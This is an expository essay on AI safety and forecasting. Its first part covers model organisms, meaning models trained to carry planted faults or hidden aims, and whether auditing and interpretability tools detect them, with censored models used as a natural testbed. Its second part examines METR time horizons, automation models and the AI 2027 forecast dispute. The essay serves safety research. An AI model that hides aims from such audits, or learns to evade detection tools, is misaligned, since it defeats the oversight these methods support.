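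This seems to contradict Minder's advice, but the result may depend on the source of the added text. de la Fuente and Conmy found that training a model on text written by a different model tends to reduce its scores on hard science questions. Mixing in the model's own answers restored most of the lost ability and preserved the trained behaviour, while a Claude model's answers to the same prompts didn't help. Adding the model's own answers only after the behaviour had been trained restored the ability but eroded the behaviour.

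De la Fuente and Conmy's toy experiments also suggest a limit to matching organisms by how often they show a behaviour. They trained a small model to put its final answer in a box, using only mathematics problems. It then boxed 10% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When each training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. A sentence that didn't mention boxes raised it to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. Two organisms could therefore behave alike on the prompts used to match them but differ widely on others because of an apparently irrelevant sentence in the training data.

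### Does looking natural make an organism a better predictor?

Integrated and distilled organisms are more natural than crude ones and harder for detection tools to read, but Wang and colleagues found cases where more natural organisms were easier. They re-examined 19 of Szablewski's OLMo organisms and found that the logit lens revealed more about the habit in organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. The rank correlation with general knowledge was 0.76. Two of the cake organisms repeated the false facts equally often, but the lens showed fewer relevant words in the one that also got stuck repeating itself in ordinary conversation.

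The relationship between damage and detectability also varied in direction among the medical organisms. The Jacobian lens revealed more racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less gender bias in models that conversed better. These are correlations, so something else about the training may have caused both the damage and the difference in detectability. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that either damaged or natural-looking organisms are the harder test.

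Distilled models may be hard test cases partly because training damaged them. They learned from text written by a different model, and de la Fuente and Conmy found that this can reduce a model's abilities. Szablewski and colleagues checked the distilled models for basic coherence and excluded one, but a coherent model can still have lost abilities that a detection tool relies on. Researchers should measure those abilities before using distilled models as realistic hard cases.

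Wang's criteria compare an organism with the original model, but a real fault might come with large changes. A model that learned to cheat over months of reinforcement learning may also reason and write differently from how it did before. Merging shrinks all the changes from fine-tuning by the same factor, which is not how a fault would arise by accident. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are only proxies for realism and that researchers could over-optimise for them. An organism could score perfectly on all of them and still store its fault differently from any natural fault.

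To find out whether natural-looking model organisms better predict how well detection tools work on natural faults, researchers would have to test the same tools on organisms and on natural faults, then see which organisms gave the closest results. They can't do this for hidden aims, because they have no natural cases in which they know whether the model has one. If no tool finds a hidden aim in a model, the model may not have one, or the tools may all have missed it.

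Censored models are a partial substitute for models built to misbehave. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, so they evidently know some of the facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions on 12 censored subjects, and tested the models on 90 questions that one of the models had answered especially inaccurately. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model and checked by another.

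Several methods made the censored models more truthful, including training them on honest answers about unrelated subjects and having them continue plain text outside the conversation format. The best tool in AuditBench also relied on continuing plain text, so results from the organisms and the censored models partly agree. However, in AuditBench the method helped only when another model supplied many varied openings, and Casademunt and colleagues measured how many true facts the models stated, not whether an investigator could discover an unknown behaviour.

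Censorship is also natural only in the sense that the people testing the tools didn't create it. The companies trained it into the models on purpose, and anyone with a reliable source can check the answers. If a model hid an aim of its own, testers would have no list of facts to check against. Researchers could still rank a set of honesty methods on organisms built in several ways, rank them again on the censored models, and see which kind of organism gave the closest ranking. That would at least test whether natural-looking organisms better predict how the methods perform on one fault that the organism builders didn't plant.

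## Can a few equations forecast the pace of AI progress?

Scaling laws relate a model's loss or scores to the compute used to train it. Forecasting what AI will do in a given year also requires predicting how much compute developers will have, how fast their methods will improve and how much AI will speed up its own development. Several forecasters have tried to do this with a few equations. The simplest attempt is a straight line fitted to measurements by METR.

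### A straight line on a logarithmic scale

METR describes an AI agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't work for two hours. It succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and usually finishes them several times faster. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. METR pays professionals to attempt most of them, then fits a curve to each agent's results:

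$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $k$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the task length at which $p$ is one half. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%.

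When METR plots horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, they lie close to a straight line. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed interval $T$:

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$$

In January, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The forecast for a year later depends on which earlier models the forecaster uses to measure the doubling time:

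| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| From 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The slowest trend line predicts tasks of about two and a half working days, and the fastest predicts tasks of more than two working weeks. Forecasters who prefer recent models can argue that developers have changed how they train agents, while those who prefer the long record can answer that growth often departs from a trend temporarily.

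In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made that January. The old trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for a possible speed-up and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

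By that date the slow line predicts about 7 hours and the fast line nearly 10. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is closer to the fast line, but its 95% interval, from about 5 hours to more than 60, includes both predictions. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR stressed how noisy the measurement was.

### How the choice of tasks changes the trend

The measured doubling time depends partly on the test. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and measured many of the same models again. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The measured doubling time since 2023 therefore dropped from 165 days to 131.

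A logarithmic scale also treats every doubling as an equal step, but some doublings may be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results from 26 AI systems and let a task's difficulty for AI depend more flexibly on the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily outside that range. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

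This matters especially for the fast line. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached an hour by early 2025. Much of that climb was in the range where extra minutes added little difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration could be an artefact of how the time scale was constructed. The later climb to several hours could not be.

METR also revised its own recent values. In March, METR (2026) reported that its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. According to Metavert's figures, the horizon of Opus 4.5 fell from about 5.3 hours to about 4.9 hours.

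The curve's shape can cause odder effects. It has only two adjustable numbers, so if an agent fails a few very easy tasks, the best fit is a shallow slope, which also keeps the predicted success rate high on very long tasks. When METR's analyst changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A better set of results had produced a worse score. Other reasonable choices also lowered the figure:

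| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Opus 4.6 falls from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

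If these errors made every horizon too high by the same factor as Opus 4.6's may be, the line would keep its slope and reach any given horizon only 65 days later at the fast rate, or 145 days later at the slow one. Errors that affect only the newest models do more harm because they change the slope, and the resulting error in the doubling time has a larger effect with every doubling.

### When the tasks run out

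The one-year forecasts from Opus 4.5 came due in November 2026, but METR's original suite was inadequate for determining which was right. It had no task longer than 30 hours. Only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. The forecasts of 19 and 93 hours are both above that limit.

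On 20 November, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about how far public models could accelerate AI research. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

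Critics had long said that the original tasks were too tidy. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR scored them automatically, that none involved working with other agents, and that few penalized mistakes or set limits on resources. He also considers the sample of human testers small and biased. METR has acknowledged most of the ways the tasks differ from real work, and it compares agents with a newcomer to a project rather than someone who knows it well. A trend line fitted to such data may correctly predict performance on tidy tasks but still be a poor guide to how much research AI can take over.

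### Eight parameters

Kwa wanted a forecast that did not depend on time horizons. In his research note for METR, the quantity to predict is $f$, the share of the tasks in AI research and development that AI can do. One equation describes how quickly software improves:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}$$

$S$ is software efficiency, or how much more a developer gets from the same compute by using better methods. $L$ is human labour and $C$ is compute. Research output is the product of the labour and compute terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set how much it rises with labour and with compute. The last term accounts for improvements getting harder to find as software gets better, and a larger $\beta$ makes them harder still.

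In this model, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI has automated 90% of the tasks, the same researchers concentrate on the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. Research output rises by much less, because $\alpha$ is well below one. Kwa's assumptions allow values from about 0.10 to 0.35, and at 0.225, the middle of that range, automating 90% of the tasks multiplies output by

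$$10^{0.225} \approx 1.7$$

if other inputs stay fixed. Automating 99% multiplies it by about 2.8. With a matching $\zeta$ of 0.675, ten times as much compute would multiply output by 4.7, so compute contributes more than near-total automation does.

The other equation turns progress into automation:

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln(CS) - \ln E)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$CS$ is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. $E$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly automation rises after that. Raising $f$ from 50% to 73% requires $e^{1/v}$ times as much effective compute. The curve flattens towards the top, so going from 50% to 99% requires about 1,000 times as much if $1/v$ is 1.5, the low end of Kwa's range, and about 240 million times as much if it is 4.2, the high end.

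He based the inputs on other forecasting models and on asking around, and calls them educated guesses. He assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks. He also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that the number of researchers doubles each year until 2029, then rises by 10% a year. The simulations sample the uncertain values many times, and in the median run $f$ passes 99% in 2032.

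A hand calculation that leaves out the feedback between AI and research gives nearly the same date. If software efficiency grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. With the middle values for $v$ and for automation in January 2026, $f$ reaches 99% after about 5.7 years, in the second half of 2031. In the full model, automation speeds up research, while slower growth in compute and harder problems slow it down. Near the median, these effects roughly cancel. The date therefore depends mainly on guesses about how fast effective compute is growing and how much of it each further step of automation needs.

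Kwa makes three conservative assumptions: that AI never automates everything, that it cannot make up for missing human labour, and that time horizons do not double faster and faster. In place of accelerating time horizons, he starts from fivefold growth in efficiency. The larger AI Futures Model makes a less conservative assumption about automation, that AI eventually takes over all coding.

Kwa makes the date earlier by simply multiplying labour and compute together, so that unlimited compute would bring unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. The AI Futures Model limits how far compute can replace labour. Kwa thinks the difference hardly matters, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period, but the simplification means that 2032 is not a strict upper bound.

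### A speed-up to compare with the model

Kwa saw little prospect of a backtest because there was a lack of past automation to test against. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* provided evidence about automation, after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement).

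If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In Kwa's equations, with $\alpha$ at 0.225, that speed-up requires 90% automation. His middle values would give only about 54% automation by October 2026, and a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. In Kwa's model, that multiple is $1/(1-f)$, where $f$ is the automated fraction, so $f$ would be 92% and research output would again be about 1.7 times as high.

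The evidence is too weak to conclude that the equations have roughly the right form and that automation is years ahead of the model's inputs. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews, a benchmark score is not the same as research output, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Two rough numbers can also agree by chance. Still, the comparison shows that the model can now be tested and found wrong, and that its inputs for early 2026 may have been too low.

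### One parameter among thirty-three

The AI Futures Model comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It treats writing code separately from research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. It first forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, and then how superhuman research taste could speed up development. Kwa's model leaves out this second phase, so it may underestimate how fast progress will be once AI can do most of the work.

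The extra detail has not made the forecast more stable. One parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less progress than the one before. By Kwa's account, changing it can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. If the current doubling takes time $T$ and each one takes $d$ times as long as the last, then $n$ doublings take

$$t = T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

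The AI Futures Model measures these steps in effective compute, but months make the sensitivity easier to see. Suppose the current doubling takes 5 months and an automated coder needs 15 doublings, which would take a horizon from one hour to about 16 years of full-time work:

| $d$ | First 3 doublings | All 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.6 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.0 | 15.0 months | 6.3 years |
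| 1.1 | 16.6 months | 13.2 years |

The three cases end a decade apart, but after more than a year of data they differ by only about three months in all, which the noise in METR's measurements could easily hide. Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the value of $d$, and prefers more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up research. The November assessment suggests that these quantities are hard to measure too.

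### The quarrel over AI 2027

The AI Futures Project had used the same kind of curve in its first forecast, which accompanied *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The supporting model forecast a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding of a leading company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and argued, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, that the model's structure had little justification and that nobody had properly checked it against past data.

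The main target was the superexponential curve, which the forecasters gave a probability of at least 40%. It began with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each doubling took 10% less time than the last. With $d$ at 0.9, the total time in the equation above never exceeds $T/(1-d)$, however many doublings it covers, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The starting horizon does not appear in that expression, so an AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would also reach an infinite horizon after 45 months.

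Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time. They argued that doublings get easier as an AI becomes more capable, so an AI with a much shorter horizon would be earlier on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but it is not evidence that doublings get easier, or that they do so by 10%.

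Two other arguments have been given for expecting AI time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. First, METR measures a task's length by how long people need for it, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Second, long tasks depend more on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialised knowledge. An improvement in planning might therefore help with many long tasks at once.

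titotal doubted both ideas. Longer projects may need an expert where shorter ones need only a tutorial, and there is less training data for them. The argument from infinity also says nothing about when growth departs from an exponential. Lifland made his own estimates of how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what they implied for the formula, and found that the curve sped up too early. He kept it because he had not found a better one that was equally simple. The curve is therefore a convenient choice more than a finding.

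titotal's most productive check was to run the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only 0.6 times the speed it would have had without any help from AI, which makes no sense if AI assistance can only help or do nothing. By 2025 the figure was 1.1. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools made progress 3% to 30% faster, not the 66% or more that this change implies.

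The cause was a mistake in the code. The model had to fill in the speed-up between 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway there, it used the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.1$$

Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which gives

$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.9$$

Correcting this one mistake moved the median date by about 9 months. With Lifland's inputs, this and other corrections moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, prompted most of the other corrections, and the forecasters paid each of them $500.

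Checking what the equations implied about past years thus exposed a large error two years before the prediction came due, without any better data. The forecasters now say they had not checked how well the model fitted past time horizons before they published it. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted those past horizons much better and the exponential one fitted them worse, though the forecasters attribute the improvement to luck.

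The forecasters preferred a more elaborate version of the model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score on a benchmark of research engineering. To estimate that date, they fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed its ceiling. If they had set the ceiling slightly below the best human score, the curve would have implied that AI would never reach that score. In the simulations, each forecaster used his own range of dates instead of the curve's date, though Lifland said the curve had informed those ranges.

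### Is a flawed forecast better than none?

The two sides agree that many curves fit past time horizons. titotal drew six, each with a story to justify it, and their forecasts for superhuman coding ranged from less than a year away to never. In another comparison, two three-parameter curves fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

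titotal accepts rough models as an exercise, but objects to people "taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". The better course, on this view, is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty and avoid actions that would do great harm if the forecast were wrong.

The forecasters answered that people have to act on some guess about the future anyway. Someone deciding whether to start law school will either consider that AI may soon change the profession or assume that it won't. Lifland thinks an explicit model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone, because others can find the model's mistakes, as titotal did. Uncertainty alone doesn't show which plan is safe, and waiting is also risky. A policy researcher who expects great changes within three years would take a different job from one who expects them in thirty.

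Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different uses. A model whose median can move by 27 months when critics correct it is not accurate enough to plan for 2027 rather than 2029. It may be good enough to persuade someone who had dismissed the possibility to take it seriously, since that requires only a probability well above zero. But the 30% probability that remained after the corrections came largely from the weight the forecasters gave to a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Anyone who relies on that number is relying on the forecasters' judgement about the curve, to which the simulations add little.

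The dispute also concerned a graph that the project published with the scenario. The graph looked like the model's output, but Lifland confirmed to titotal that it was only a rough illustration. New results that fell on its line therefore could not count as evidence for the model, although some readers might have taken them as support. A simplified forecast is easier to misread this way than a scaling law because most of its audience will see one curve and not the code.

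### Agreement between related models

After trying several variations on the AI Futures Model, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. His own model leaves out time horizons, research taste and the possibility of full automation, yet in most runs it still reaches 99% automation in the early 2030s. Rejecting the superexponential curve is therefore not enough to dismiss the conclusion.

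But Kwa derived his model from the larger one and took some inputs from it, including the approximate course of compute after 2030. Both models assume that automation rises smoothly with effective compute. If the last few per cent of research tasks need an ability that does not come with more effective compute, both will be wrong. As with Levins's models of populations, agreement between the two shows only that the result does not depend on the assumptions that differ between them.

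The models also predict different events. An automated coder can do all of a company's coding, while 99% automation in Kwa's model covers research and development as a whole, with people doing the rest. Two dates in the early 2030s therefore do not necessarily confirm each other. A forecast built from an unrelated starting point, such as yearly records of which tasks companies hand over to AI, would be a stronger check, even if its date were less precise.

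### Grading the forecast

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 with what happened. It concluded that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If everything continued at that pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027.

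That is a good result for a detailed scenario, but a weak test of the equations. Over a single year, a curve that becomes infinite in 2029 looks almost the same as an exponential. A grade of 65% also combines many different measures, and an average pace can hide a stall in one of them.

By November, commentators disagreed about whether new evidence showed that the scenario had been too slow or too fast. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario or METR's trend implied, and that the gap is widening.

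Naam relies largely on OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. These figures are hard to reconcile with AI doing more than 90% of research tasks, although they come from a different company.

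Treating each range of task lengths as a single length near its middle allows a rough fit of METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months, which is between METR's fast and slow trends. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These values are very uncertain because they lie outside OpenAI's reported ranges, but they suggest that both readings could have a basis, because agents improved quickly on work they usually failed but barely at all on work a researcher could hand over without checking.

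The original *AI 2027* model used horizons at an 80% success rate, whereas the best-known version of METR's graph uses 50%. On OpenAI's data, a forecast of steady doubling would be judged right at one success rate and wrong at the other.
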